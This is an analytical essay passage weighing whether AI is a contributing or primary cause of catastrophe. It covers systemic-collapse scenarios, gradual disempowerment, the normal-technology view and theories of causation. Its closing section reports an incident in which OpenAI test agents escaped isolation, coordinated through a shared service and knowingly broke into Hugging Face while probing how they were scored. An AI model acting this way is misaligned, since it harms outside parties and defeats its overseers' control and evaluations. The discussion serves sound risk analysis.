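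Part of her aim is to connect two groups of researchers who often fail to engage with each other's arguments. In 2023 the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told CNN that his concerns about existential risk differed from those of the AI ethicist Timnit Gebru, which he did not consider "existentially serious". If biased software, surveillance and false information can compound into a catastrophe, this division is a mistake, and people who study such harms are also studying existential risk.

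Kasirzadeh takes her method from systems analysis, which treats the world as a set of parts that affect one another. A catastrophe develops in four stages:

1. A small disturbance occurs somewhere, such as a software bug in one AI model.
2. It spreads along existing connections. One trading error, for example, can set off a chain of automated responses in financial markets.
3. The effects grow as they spread. Other systems build on faulty output, or the failure of one component overloads its neighbours.
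4. The whole system crosses a threshold and changes abruptly, like a glass that shatters under increasing pressure.

A simple calculation shows why the third and fourth stages matter so much. Suppose each unit of disruption causes, on average, $g$ further units in the next round. The total from one initial unit is then

$$1 + g + g^2 + g^3 + \dots = \frac{1}{1-g} \quad \text{if } g < 1.$$

One unit of damage eventually becomes two if $g$ is 0.5, five if it is 0.8, and ten if it is 0.9. If $g$ reaches 1, the sum has no limit, and the damage keeps growing until something not included in the calculation stops it. A modest increase in how strongly systems disturb one another can therefore add far more damage when $g is already close to 1 than when it is well below it. Kasirzadeh does not estimate how close to 1 $g$ is now.

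She concentrates on the economic, political and military parts of the world system. AI might replace routine office work, for example, with most of the gains going to people who are already well off. Governments might expand surveillance, citizens might resist it, and that resistance might give governments a reason to expand it further. Military AI affects both the economy and politics, since it influences where states spend their money and how they deal with each other.

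### The perfect storm

Kasirzadeh illustrates the hypothesis with a scenario set in 2040, which she calls the "perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement.

By then, AI assistants manage much of daily life, and even mirrors and refrigerators exchange data. Fake videos and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Criminals hack household devices and combine them into networks that can attack power grids, while private laboratories with little expertise use AI to develop deadlier pathogens. Surveillance has spread through democracies as well as autocracies, so people censor themselves.

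The economy is also doing badly. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and few new ones have appeared because AI systems now maintain themselves. Proposals for a universal basic income have run into political limits and resistance to the necessary taxes. The richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Trade has split into an American and a Chinese bloc, each with its own technology and financial system.

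Then an AI-driven cyber-attack shuts down power grids on three continents. Markets crash and riots follow. People who have learned to distrust everything they see do not cooperate with efforts to restore order, and AI systems in hospitals and communication networks start to fail under the strain. Governments are too busy with their own crises to help one another. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars, and Kasirzadeh describes the irreversible collapse of civilisation as a real possibility.

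The scenario clearly shows how one harm could make the next one worse. For example, fake videos could make it much harder to govern a country during a blackout. The trigger fits the hypothesis less well. Kasirzadeh says elsewhere in the article that a modest disturbance could be enough once society is fragile, but her trigger is a simultaneous attack on three continents, which would be a disaster even in a healthy society. The scenario's background also includes engineered pathogens, which might be catastrophic without any accumulation of smaller harms.

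The scenario does not show how likely any of this is, and its vividness may make it seem more probable than it is. Each extra detail makes this story less likely, although many other sequences could lead to the same outcome. Kasirzadeh concludes that there is "no inherent reason" to consider the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one. But having no reason to rank one hypothesis above the other does not make them equally probable, and both could be very unlikely.

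### Her replies to two objections

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that societal collapse differs from the existential catastrophes people usually fear from AI, because humanity has survived the collapse of past civilisations. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected than any past civilisation, so a collapse in one region can quickly spread everywhere, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed.

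This reply only partly succeeds. A permanent collapse would be an existential catastrophe, and a global one would leave no intact neighbours to help the survivors rebuild. But the objection is about whether people would recover, and the reply only explains why a collapse might spread. COVID-19 is an awkward example for Kasirzadeh because the disruption spread around the world within weeks, yet most economies recovered within a few years. Grey and Segerie mention an argument that irrecoverable collapse is possible but extremely improbable. To answer the objection, Kasirzadeh would need to explain what prevents recovery, which her scenario does not cover.

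Another objection is that the model is too complex to use, because nobody can track how countless small disruptions will combine. Kasirzadeh replies that the complexity is an advantage. The world is complicated, she says, and the paperclip example is elegant only because it leaves this out. She argues that recognising the connections would help regulators watch for warning signs, much as financial regulators look for risks to the whole banking system. She also recommends computer simulations.

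Kasirzadeh is right that a simple model can be wrong, but a complicated one isn't necessarily usable. A regulator has to know which thresholds matter before issuing a warning, and she leaves that choice to later work. She also says that researchers still have to develop the necessary models and check them against historical data and experiments. The banking precedent is only partly encouraging, because regulators had far better data on banks than anyone has on social trust, and most of them still missed the build-up to the 2008 financial crisis.

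*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) shows how hard it is to model these risks both realistically and simply. It classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and non-linear, with many AI systems involved. Its flowchart, however, follows a single sequence in which more capable AI leads to widespread use, widespread use displaces workers, and people can no longer afford basic necessities. We can examine each step of this sequence, but it omits the interactions between harms that are central to Kasirzadeh's hypothesis.

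Her model can still be used more modestly, as a guide to where society may be fragile. An electricity regulator could find out whether several national grids depend on the same AI software, or whether hospitals could work for a week without it, without having to predict the collapse of civilisation. The answers would be useful even if the accumulative hypothesis turned out to be false. The objection does not rule out this use, but the model cannot yet be used to estimate existential risk.

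### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes a slow route to catastrophe that does not require a collapse. Economies, cultures and states serve people reasonably well, and the paper attributes this partly to explicit influences, such as voting and consumers' purchasing choices, and partly to implicit ones. For example, a government that relies on workers for revenue and soldiers for defence has a reason to keep them healthy, educated and fairly content, even if its leaders care nothing for them.

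AI could remove a state's reasons to look after its citizens by replacing human labour and thought. If machines generate most of the state's revenue and guard its borders, it loses little by neglecting its citizens. Strikes would have no force if nobody needed the strikers' work. Some political scientists see a milder version of this in countries that live on oil revenue and need little tax from their people.

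Institutions already reward some things that are bad for people, and AI could pursue those rewards more effectively than human employees do. For instance, a company that profits from holding attention could become much better at it. The economy, politics and culture also affect one another. Companies with more economic power have more influence on politics, and people in a culture full of AI-generated material could come to see handing decisions to AI as normal. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could eventually lose their influence permanently.

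All of this could happen without an AI system that seeks power or a sudden jump in capability, even if everyone involved acted sensibly. A firm that kept human managers would lose business to one with faster and cheaper AI managers, and a government might face the same pressure from its rivals. Ord described a similar idea early on, which he called a "slow slide", though he did not make it his main scenario.

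The loss of control would have to be permanent, and Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegation alone does not make it so, because people may keep the right to take decisions back and have institutions that can enforce it. A town that lets software run its buses can still stop using the software. Proponents of the argument have to show that people would lose every realistic means of taking back control across the whole of society. They must also explain why the result would be so bad, since people could in principle lose control and remain prosperous. Kulveit and colleagues fear that institutions with no need for people would eventually stop providing for them. This prediction is plausible, but no society has yet been in this position.

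The argument also depends on AI that outperforms people in many connected fields and can replace most of the people in them. Near-term AI matters as an early stage of that replacement. Replacing a tenth of a country's office workers may reduce its citizens' influence only slightly, but it may also make the next tenth easier to replace.

### Whether people would resist

Both slow accounts depend on society failing to correct itself. Jedlička (2026) objects in *Why do we need social singularity?* that Kasirzadeh and Kulveit's group include feedback that makes things worse but none that slows them down. In their accounts, people look on while society slides towards catastrophe. He finds this hard to reconcile with history, in which disruptive technology has repeatedly provoked organised resistance. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines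 in the 1830s. More recently, striking Hollywood writers demanded rules on the use of AI. Jedlička notes that the people now at risk of losing their jobs are often skilled professionals, who may be better at organising.

In the calculation above, resistance could lower $g$ by interrupting the spread of damage. Kasirzadeh's model allows for some of this, because her diagram shows small recoveries and she thinks society's ability to correct itself diminishes with time. But she assumes this decline more than she argues for it. When she discusses resistance, in the example of surveillance, it only makes governments clamp down harder. Kulveit and colleagues also consider revolt, but Jedlička says they assume that an AI-enhanced security apparatus would contain it.

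Jedlička also doubts that disempowerment would be worldwide. The European Union has strong traditions of workers' rights and social security, China's ruling party tightly controls the country's economy, and the United States has left companies much freer. AI will therefore probably spread at different speeds and with different results. This is a serious problem for Kulveit and colleagues, since a single large region where people stayed in charge might prevent a permanent global loss of control. They could answer that such a region would fall behind economically and militarily until it had to copy the others. The strength of that answer depends on how large an advantage the other regions would gain by replacing people.

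Resistance may not make society safer. Jedlička concedes that the machine-breakers often had only a short-lived effect. He also expects that anticipation of very advanced AI could cause severe social conflict before any such AI exists, a discontinuity he calls a "social singularity". A society in open conflict might avoid the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe but become worse at dealing with other problems.

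### How the slow accounts differ from the risk-factor view

On the risk-factor view, AI increases a danger, such as nuclear war, that would exist without it. In Kasirzadeh's scenario, AI causes most of the weaknesses and also carries out the attack that triggers the collapse, so the catastrophe would not happen without AI. Gradual disempowerment goes further, because the loss of human influence is itself the catastrophe and requires no separate hazard, such as a missile launch or the release of a virus.

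Whether AI is itself the main danger affects what would make us safer. If AI mattered only because it made nuclear war more likely, states could remove most of the danger by dismantling their warheads, without changing anything about AI. But nuclear disarmament would not stop institutions from losing their need for people, and in Kasirzadeh's scenario it would help only at the end, when the wars begin.

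The line is less sharp for Kasirzadeh's hypothesis than for her scenario, because she allows for outside stress. Suppose AI had weakened trust and made power grids more fragile over twenty years, and a huge volcanic eruption then caused the collapse. Both her account and Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's would describe the same events. AI would be a vulnerability and the volcano would be the hazard, and the remaining disagreement would be about how much of the weakness came from AI.

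## The case against the risk-factor framing

Some critics question an assumption made by everyone who argues about how much of society's weakness comes from AI, which is that "risk factor" is a useful description. These critics range from admirers of Ord's book to computer scientists who think talk of extinction does harm.

### A label that fits almost anything

Ord suggests looking for risk factors among the things that put humanity under stress or make it worse at making decisions. These could include recessions, corruption and bad schools. In an online discussion of the idea, one commenter proposed another risk factor, society's failure to give existential risks enough priority. It could be as great as all existential risks combined, since a society that took them seriously enough might prevent most of them. But knowing this doesn't help anyone decide what to do because, as the commenter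 admitted, anyone who wanted to reduce this factor would have to go back to the individual dangers, such as advanced AI.

Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's graph has a similar weakness, because one could draw the same kind of graph for air travel, which spreads viruses, emits carbon dioxide and lets armies move quickly.

The best reply is to estimate how much each factor adds to existential risk. Ord estimates that great-power war adds 1.7 percentage points, about 170 times his estimate of 1 in 10,000 for all natural risks combined. He concludes that a philanthropist may do better to work on war than on detecting asteroids. Even if his estimate for war were ten times too high, it would still exceed his estimate for all natural risks.

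A size also forces people to say where the extra risk comes from. Suppose we assign every possible existential catastrophe to exactly one hazard $h$, with AI itself among the hazards. For a factor at level $f$, the total risk is then

$$\Pr(X \mid f) = \sum_h \Pr(X \text{ through } h \mid f)$$

A factor can add to the total only by raising at least one of these terms. The commenter's factor raises them more or less by definition, because it means doing too little about them. By contrast, the claim that AI makes nuclear war more likely is about one term and could be false.

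This makes the concept of a risk factor defensible, but it does little yet to justify singling out AI, because nobody has a well-supported figure for how much AI contributes to existential risk. For now, calling AI an existential risk factor identifies a place to look for danger but gives no reason to prioritize AI over corruption or bad schools.

### Whether AI raises or lowers the total

It may even be unclear whether a factor raises or lowers existential risk. Ord lists global economic stagnation among his stressors. One reader of his book agrees that stagnation probably raises existential risk, but thinks Ord sounds too sure. A stagnant world would have less money for vaccines, but it would also take longer to invent new weapons. Growth could even protect a poor world and endanger a rich one. Ord accepts that some variables raise risk over part of their range and lower it over another,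 and says we may have to treat them as a more complicated kind of factor.

AI seems at least as likely to behave like this, because the term covers so many different tools. Some of them could give earlier warning of an outbreak, speed up the search for a treatment or improve forecasts of a crisis. Suppose, as before, that AI's effects on politics make every catastrophe except an AI takeover 10% more likely. If AI's benefits also cut the same risks by 15%, the two effects together multiply those risks by 1.1 × 0.85, or about 0.94. On Ord's figures, existential risk would then fall by roughly 0.4 percentage points, and AI would be a security factor. Both percentages are invented, but nothing we know rules out a result like this.

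Defenders of the framing can answer that nobody has to accept or reject AI as a whole. A government could welcome AI in vaccine research and still keep it away from decisions to launch nuclear weapons. AI's net effect matters a great deal when deciding whether to slow down all AI development, but much less when deciding about one use.

I find this reply convincing, but accepting it means giving up the claim that near-term AI as a whole is a risk factor, in favor of narrower claims about particular uses, which are easier to test.

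### Whether the existential label distracts from present harms

In May 2023 many well-known AI researchers signed a statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues objected in *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* that this could draw attention away from surveillance, disinformation and the military misuse of AI. They point out that governments can pass only so many laws a year and researchers can study only so many problems. They compare the argument for giving extinction priority to Pascal's wager, because if we treat extinction as infinitely bad, even a minute chance of it outweighs every ordinary harm and no further debate is possible.

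They also think some remedies conflict. Restricting the open release of AI models might help prevent an AI system from escaping human control, but it could also make AI less transparent and help monopolies. They think that focusing on existential risk distracts from known harms, but that attending to known harms does not hinder work on existential risk.

They argue against the fear of a rogue superintelligence. They accept that flawed, fairly unintelligent AI in a nuclear strike system could have drastic consequences, and they name nuclear war and pandemics among the problems that fear of AI might crowd out. A supporter of the amplifier view could agree with much of this.

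Part of the objection still applies to that view. Facial recognition that tracks dissidents is bad enough to justify rules today. Someone who calls it an existential risk factor has to add that the regime using it might spread worldwide and last forever, and a legislator who finds this far-fetched may dismiss the whole case for rules. The label could also affect whose views get attention. After an Anthropic researcher resigned in September 2026 with a warning about extinction, Prospect's *We’re all going to die, but not from AI* criticized the media for deferring to people who build AI and sidelining its critics.

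The second worry seems smaller for risk factors than for a takeover, because specialists in epidemics or nuclear command are better placed than AI developers to judge many of the claims. As for the first, how bad a harm could become affects what we should do about it. If surveillance only invades people's privacy, courts can compensate them afterwards. Prevention is worth much more if surveillance could keep a regime in power permanently, because there may never be a chance to undo the harm.

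In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested one version of the claim that people are distracted. They ran three preregistered online survey experiments with 10,800 participants in total. Some participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, while others read headlines about its benefits or its immediate harms, such as bias. The participants then said how much various risks worried them.

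The headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Overall, people were much more concerned about the immediate harms. Hoes is unlikely to have reached this result out of a wish to defend existential worries, since she called them "sci-fi doom" when she announced it. *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes* objects to that phrase but welcomes the finding, and treats the distraction claim as refuted.

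That goes too far. Survey participants can say they are very worried about every risk, but a parliament with time for only one AI bill has to choose. Richards and colleagues were mainly concerned with this kind of limit, which a survey of the public cannot measure. Reading a few headlines also influences people much less than years of news coverage. Hoes's own summary, in the University of Zurich announcement, is that talk of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. Finding out about legislators and funders would require comparing their agendas and grants before and after 2023.

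### AI as a normal technology

The most developed alternative is *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, expecting it to transform society, but over decades, and they think people can and should stay in control of it. Their companion piece, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), adds that "normal" does not mean mundane or predictable.

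"AI as Normal Technology" predicts slow change because new capabilities take time to come into use. After researchers invent a method, companies have to turn it into products, people have to adopt them, and organisations have to rearrange their work. Factories gained little from electricity for nearly forty years after Edison's first central power station, until their owners redesigned them around production lines. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but it was used in only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

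Change is even slower where mistakes are dangerous. One tool for predicting sepsis did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. Experiences like this make institutions cautious, so Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to notice most failures before giving AI any decisions that could cause a catastrophe.

An incident in July 2026 complicates this argument. OpenAI agents broke into another company's systems during an evaluation. The break-in didn't require anyone to adopt the agents first, so hospitals' and factories' caution about adopting AI offered no protection against it.

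### Arms races and misuse

Narayanan and Kapoor regard arms races as an old problem with a known solution. Mining, meatpacking and steamboat companies all cut back on safety to compete while other people bore the consequences, and the races ended once regulation made the companies bear them. With self-driving cars, they argue, the market has helped as well. Waymo was cautious and became the leader in safety, while Cruise and Uber took more risks and had to give up. The example covers only four companies, including Tesla, but it shows that carelessness can be bad for business.

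"AI as Normal Technology" argues that countries have no straightforward reason to race each other into careless use of civilian AI, since accidents mostly hurt the country that allows them. Similarly, states raced to build nuclear weapons but not nuclear power stations.

The essay makes two exceptions that matter a great deal for the risk-factor view. It explicitly leaves out military AI, where Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's graph has its most important arrows, and it concedes that social media went badly. TikTok pushed its competitors to rely more on recommendation algorithms, regulators were slow to act, and researchers still disagree about how much harm these algorithms did. It is hard to make a company pay for a harm when nobody can show who caused it. The social media case supports part of the route from recommender systems to worse political decisions.

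The Knight First Amendment Institute essay argues that developers cannot prevent misuse by making the model itself safe, because the model lacks the context to tell what its output will be used for. A request for a persuasive email looks much the same whether it is meant for marketing or phishing. The main defences therefore have to act after the model has produced its output, as spam filters do when they block phishing emails.

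Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to biological weapons. They expect terrorists to find some use for language models, but say this does not make bioterrorism an AI risk "any more than it is an internet risk". Controls on dangerous materials and equipment would work whether or not the attacker had used AI.

This is a good argument about where to put the defences, but it does not show that AI leaves the danger unchanged. Suppose 100 groups try to make a weapon and the controls stop 99. If AI doubles the number of attempts, the controls have to stop 199 out of 200 to keep successes at one. The same controls may be the right remedy, but how strict they need to be depends on how much AI adds to the danger.

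### Resilience and its limits

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to rely mainly on resilience, meaning society's capacity to deal with harm. They use the word more broadly than Cotton-Barratt and his co-authors, to cover measures that make harm less likely as well as those that limit it. Their examples include a free press, early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and help for defenders who want to use AI.

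Some critics of the risk-factor framing oppose nonproliferation, which would keep powerful AI in a few hands by requiring licences or banning openly released models. The knowledge needed to build such models is already widespread, and training them keeps getting cheaper. If everyone depended on a handful of models, a flaw in one could also affect all its users at once, as computer worms spread in the 2000s because so many machines ran Windows.

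In May 2026 the two men replied to the journalist Derek Thompson in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. Thompson had accepted their account of the labour market but thought AI's dangers abnormal enough to justify keeping some products off the market. They answered that slow adoption was never their reason for being calm about misuse, since an attacker does not have to reorganise a company before doing harm. They argued that the risk of misuse depends on whether a new capability helps attackers or defenders more.

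Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is cybersecurity. Programs that find software flaws far faster than any person have been freely available for years, and they have become standard tools for defenders. Security was worse on the early internet, when fifteen-year-olds brought down major websites. Narayanan and Kapoor do not expect the arrival of AI to go smoothly by default either, and they say schools, hospitals and power grids will be "at real risk". Restricting the best models might help for a while, but openly available ones are only months behind.

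I doubt the precedent extends to the worst cases. Defenders of computer networks improved through many rounds of attack and repair, none of them fatal. After an engineered pandemic, there might be no second round. Narayanan and Kapoor propose sensible measures against one, such as better screening of orders for synthetic DNA, but these have to work before the attack.

They also admit that governments have so far done little to build resilience, which requires new laws, money and cooperation between many agencies. They think the American federal government is bad at all three. If so, AI may be adding to the danger while the defences are missing, which is the amplifier view.

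### How far the two views conflict

The two views have more in common than the word "normal" suggests. The 2025 essay lists job losses, concentration of power, mass surveillance and the erosion of trust among AI's likely harms, and describes AI as "an amplifier of existing instabilities in our society". That description also fits Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen's view. Both views hold that AI can do serious damage without becoming superintelligent, and that we should repair the weaknesses it makes worse.

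The disagreement is over how bad the result could be. Narayanan and Kapoor think such harms are extremely serious but unlikely to be existential, though they give little argument for why they are unlikely to be existential. They also reject the use of probabilities for existential risk from AI because, as with Ord's numbers, there are no past cases to check them against, and there is no precise model either. If they are right, no figure from Ord's formula should guide policy. But their own claim that the harms are unlikely to be existential is also a judgement of probability, even though it doesn't include a number.

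Another of their distinctions supports the amplifier view. They call a takeover by misaligned AI speculative because its true probability may be zero. They don't say this about nuclear war, where the uncertainty is mostly about how events will turn out. An AI system that made nuclear war more likely would therefore add to a danger they already accept as real.

Their framework is also explicitly conditional. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (July 2026) said the framework holds "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for instance through recursive self-improvement, in which each AI system builds a better one. He takes the possibility seriously but is not very worried about it.

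In November 2026 METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a study of Anthropic that bears on this condition. *Iron Makes Iron*, a post by an OpenAI employee, reports METR's finding that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Salvaggio (2026) reports in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* that METR attributed 80% of the acceleration to AI's help with writing code, though "with substantial uncertainty". Anthropic had commissioned the study shortly before selling shares to the public, and it removed the most useful evidence from the published version. Other critics point out that Anthropic's spending on computing power had grown even faster than its models' capabilities.

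Even if the finding is right, a doubled rate of progress is not necessarily a discontinuity, and it is weak evidence of how fast ordinary businesses change. Mint's *Data-centre slowdown*, an opinion piece from the same month, describes mainstream companies as still slow to adopt AI. The finding matters more for misuse. If attackers can use new capabilities at once while hospitals and governments take years to prepare, faster progress gives the defenders less time, even if Narayanan and Kapoor are right about the economy.

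## Contributing cause or primary cause

People who call AI a risk factor treat it as a contributing cause, which raises the chance or severity of a catastrophe that something else drives. People who call it the main danger treat it as the primary cause, which starts and drives the catastrophe. The distinction is hard to draw, and some people doubt that it exists. For example, if criminals use AI to attack a hospital that has had no time to prepare, we could blame the criminals, the AI or the lack of preparation.

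### The symmetry objection

The writer of *On the difference between x-risks and x-risk factors*, an EA Forum post, suspects that existential risks ("x-risks") and risk factors are much the same thing. Let X be an existential catastrophe and Y a supposed risk factor, such as a great-power war. If a war makes a catastrophe more likely, then a catastrophe also makes it more likely that there was a war. The two probabilities even rise in the same proportion:

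$$\frac{\Pr(X \mid Y)}{\Pr(X)} = \frac{\Pr(X, Y)}{\Pr(X)\Pr(Y)} = \frac{\Pr(Y \mid X)}{\Pr(Y)}$$

Suppose that, of 1,000 equally likely futures, 200 contain a great-power war, 40 contain an existential catastrophe and 20 contain both. The probability of a catastrophe is 4% overall and 10% in futures with a war. The probability of a war is 20% overall and 50% in futures with a catastrophe. Both probabilities rise by a factor of 2.5, so we cannot tell from them alone which event is the risk factor.

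To tell which factor causes the other, we need to know what would happen if someone changed one of them from outside. Knowing which came first isn't enough. A barometer falls before a storm, but holding the needle up wouldn't prevent the storm. A commenter on the post makes this point, following the computer scientist Judea Pearl, and traces causation to the difference between what someone manipulates and what changes as a result. The commenter notes that Newton's equation F = ma doesn't specify a causal direction, but when someone pushes a sofa, the push causes the sofa to move and not the other way round.

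Pearl writes Pr(X | Y) for the probability of X when we observe Y, and Pr(X | do(Y)) for its probability when someone brings Y about. If observing Y makes X more likely, then observing X also makes Y more likely, but this symmetry need not hold for interventions. Starting a great-power war might well lead to an existential catastrophe, but causing a catastrophe by some other means would not bring about an earlier war.

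The same distinction applies to evidence about AI. Suppose researchers find that countries with more military AI come close to war more often. Hostility between governments might explain both, in which case banning military AI would leave the danger of war unchanged. Researchers would do better to study countries that received their AI late for an unrelated reason, such as a supplier's bankruptcy, and see whether they behaved differently in the meantime.

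Intervention shows the direction of causation, but not which of several causes is primary. In the post's example, a pandemic devastates humanity and a war then causes permanent collapse. The writer asks whether the war must be the existential risk because it came last, although people usually think of the pandemic as the risk and the war as the factor. Doctors use almost the opposite rule on death certificates, where the underlying cause is the disease or injury that began the chain of events leading to death. By that rule, the pandemic would be the underlying cause of the collapse if it led to the war.

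The word "risk" adds to the confusion. Kasirzadeh distinguishes four uses: a bad event that may happen, the cause of such an event, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its cost. In her example of the last use, a 1% chance of wrong medical advice and an average liability claim of $500,000 give a risk of $5,000 per consultation. If "risk" means a cause, every genuine risk factor is also a risk.

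According to the commenter, what counts as a factor also depends on what someone is working on. An expert in biological threats treats great-power conflict as an external factor, while someone trying to prevent a nuclear war between India and Pakistan treats bioterrorism as one. A nuclear planner may worry that faulty AI makes war more likely, while an AI regulator worries that nuclear weapons make faulty AI more dangerous, and both could be describing the same accident. If "risk factor" meant only this, readers who saw AI called a risk factor would learn what the speaker works on but very little about AI.

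### Causes that work together

A cause does not have to guarantee its effect. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* explains, smoking is a cause of lung cancer because smokers are more likely than non-smokers to develop it, even though many never do. AI could therefore be a cause of nuclear war even if armies used it for decades without one.

To decide what caused a particular event, lawyers and philosophers often start with the but-for test, in which they ask whether the event would have happened without the supposed cause. The philosopher J. L. Mackie thought something like this test was central to our ordinary idea of causation. According to *Notes on Chapter 1 of Mackie's The Cement of the Universe*, he also saw that it has problems when an event has more causes than it needs.

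AI could easily produce a case in which the but-for test gives one result for a single product and another for the technology as a whole. Suppose an attacker gets the same missing instruction from two companies' chatbots, and either answer would have been enough. Neither chatbot passes the test, because the attack would have gone ahead without it. But if the attacker would have failed with no chatbot at all, AI as a whole does pass.

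The test also counts too many things as causes. When a short circuit burns down a house, the test counts both the short circuit and the oxygen in the air as causes, because the fire required both. Mackie treated oxygen as part of the "causal field", the background we take for granted when we ask what caused something. Houses that never catch fire also contain oxygen, so oxygen cannot explain why this one did.

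Mackie called the short circuit an INUS condition, an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of an *unnecessary* but *sufficient* condition. The short circuit could not have burned the house down alone, but it was enough together with nearby flammable material and the lack of a sprinkler. Those other conditions would not have caused the fire without the short circuit. The combination was unnecessary because the house could have burned down in another way, such as by arson.

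The epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman described disease in a similar way, using pie diagrams. Each pie is a set of component causes that together produce the disease, and the disease does not occur through that pie if any slice is missing. For example, children with the inherited condition phenylketonuria cannot properly break down phenylalanine, a substance in most protein, and they can suffer severe brain damage if they eat a normal diet. The diet would be harmless without the faulty gene, and a special diet started soon after birth prevents most of the damage. The gene and the diet each account for all of the damage, so it makes no sense to ask which did more.

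We also can't identify the primary cause by asking which cause has the strongest effect, because the strength of a cause depends on how common the other conditions it needs are. Suppose a false alarm from an AI system leads to a nuclear launch only if the country's leaders already expect an attack. If they expect one on one day in a thousand, almost every false alarm is harmless. If relations worsen until they expect one every other day, each false alarm becomes 500 times as likely to lead to a launch, even though the AI system hasn't changed.

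When causes act jointly, none of them has to be primary. But an arsonist still differs from a short circuit, because the arsonist sets out to burn the house down, picks the method and may try another if the first fails.

### Tests for a primary cause

Whether AI is a contributing cause or the primary cause of a catastrophe depends on whether it started the chain of events, whether it chose the harmful steps, and whether people could have stopped it. AI is closest to being the primary cause if it did both and people could not realistically have intervened.

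"Chose" here means that the system selected one of several possible actions without a person specifying it, and doesn't imply consciousness or guilt. Because people build every AI system, the chain of causes can always be traced back to a human act. Even in the decisive scenario, Kasirzadeh gives the single cause as the *creation* of a misaligned superintelligence, which is a human act. The useful test is therefore whether the harmful sequence began with an action that nobody had asked for.

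| Case | Did AI start the chain? | Did AI choose the harmful steps? | Could people have stopped it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fake video in a crisis | No | No | Yes, with time to check |
| Commander who follows AI advice | Yes, if it raised a false alarm | In practice, perhaps | Only if the commander could judge the advice |
| Attacker helped by a chatbot | No | Mostly not | Often |
| OpenAI's agents in July 2026 | Partly | Yes | Yes, it seems |

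An example of the first case is a border crisis in which someone posts an AI-generated video of a president ordering an attack, and the other side prepares to strike first. AI is a contributing cause here because the crisis was already under way, a person requested and posted the video, and officials could have telephoned the other capital to check it. It is perhaps a replaceable cause, since a crude forgery might have worked as well. AI would have a larger role if a recommender system had spread the video to millions of people before anyone could check it, but people would still decide whether to strike.

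AI's role is harder to classify when a warning system reports missiles that do not exist and recommends a counter-attack, and a commander approves. Officially, a person made the decision, but with ninety seconds and no other source of information, the commander hardly had a choice. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Global Risk*, a short companion to *Converging Risks* for policymakers, warns that a human in the loop is "only meaningful if that human can actually exercise judgment". Armed forces could test whether commanders do so by including deliberately wrong recommendations in exercises. AI would be an adviser if commanders rejected nine out of ten, whereas it would in effect be making the decisions if they approved nearly all of them.

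The Federation of American Scientists describes AI-assisted hacking as existing malicious intent combined with greater capability. The attacker already intends harm before using the AI, starts the chain of events and picks the target, so the chatbot is a contributing cause even if the attack would have failed without it. This changes if the attacker tells an AI agent to do as much damage as possible and leaves it to work. The attacker still starts the chain, but the agent selects the targets and methods, and the attacker may not be able to stop it.

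### The July 2026 intrusion

The fourth case is a real incident from July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well its models could break into software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the company had switched off many of the safeguards its public products have, so that it could measure what the models could do. It ran many copies as separate agents and meant to keep them isolated from each other and from the internet. The agents got around these controls and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

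Some of the tasks were apparently impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident. The agents kept trying anyway, and some found a way to leave messages for one another through a shared software service.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 joined the attack. The agents already had a way to produce the answers they needed, but in their written reasoning they assumed that the scoring system would also check how they had got them. They searched Hugging Face largely for clues about how the scoring worked. OpenAI had not included such a check, so the break-in did not improve their scores.

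AI was the primary cause if the test is who chose the harmful steps. OpenAI had asked the agents to attack the software in the test, but nobody had told them to attack another company. METR found that agents recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task, and joined it anyway. More than 90% of the 533 agents already active on the message board quickly took part. A few refused. One wrote that the activity was "clearly unethical" and left. Another stopped over similar doubts, then continued after a different agent posted "GO".

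It is less clear whether AI started the chain. No person requested the first unauthorised message, but people set the impossible tasks and removed the safeguards. The behaviour may also have originated in training. OpenAI found that attempts to cheat by probing hidden files and settings became more common during a training run that contributed to the main model involved, and that training then reinforced them.

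People could probably have stopped the break-in. In late May, a team at OpenAI saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. OpenAI's technical report acknowledges that an alert on 27 June led staff to a test in which agents were doing this, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the run. OpenAI did not connect its agents to the break-in until 20 July, a week after Hugging Face had cut off their access. OpenAI says its system for monitoring models' reasoning, which it had not applied to these tests, would have raised an alarm more than a day before the break-in. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI had already used what it learned from the incident to improve its monitoring. METR could not check the estimate because its agreement with OpenAI did not cover the safeguards or how the behaviour arose in training.

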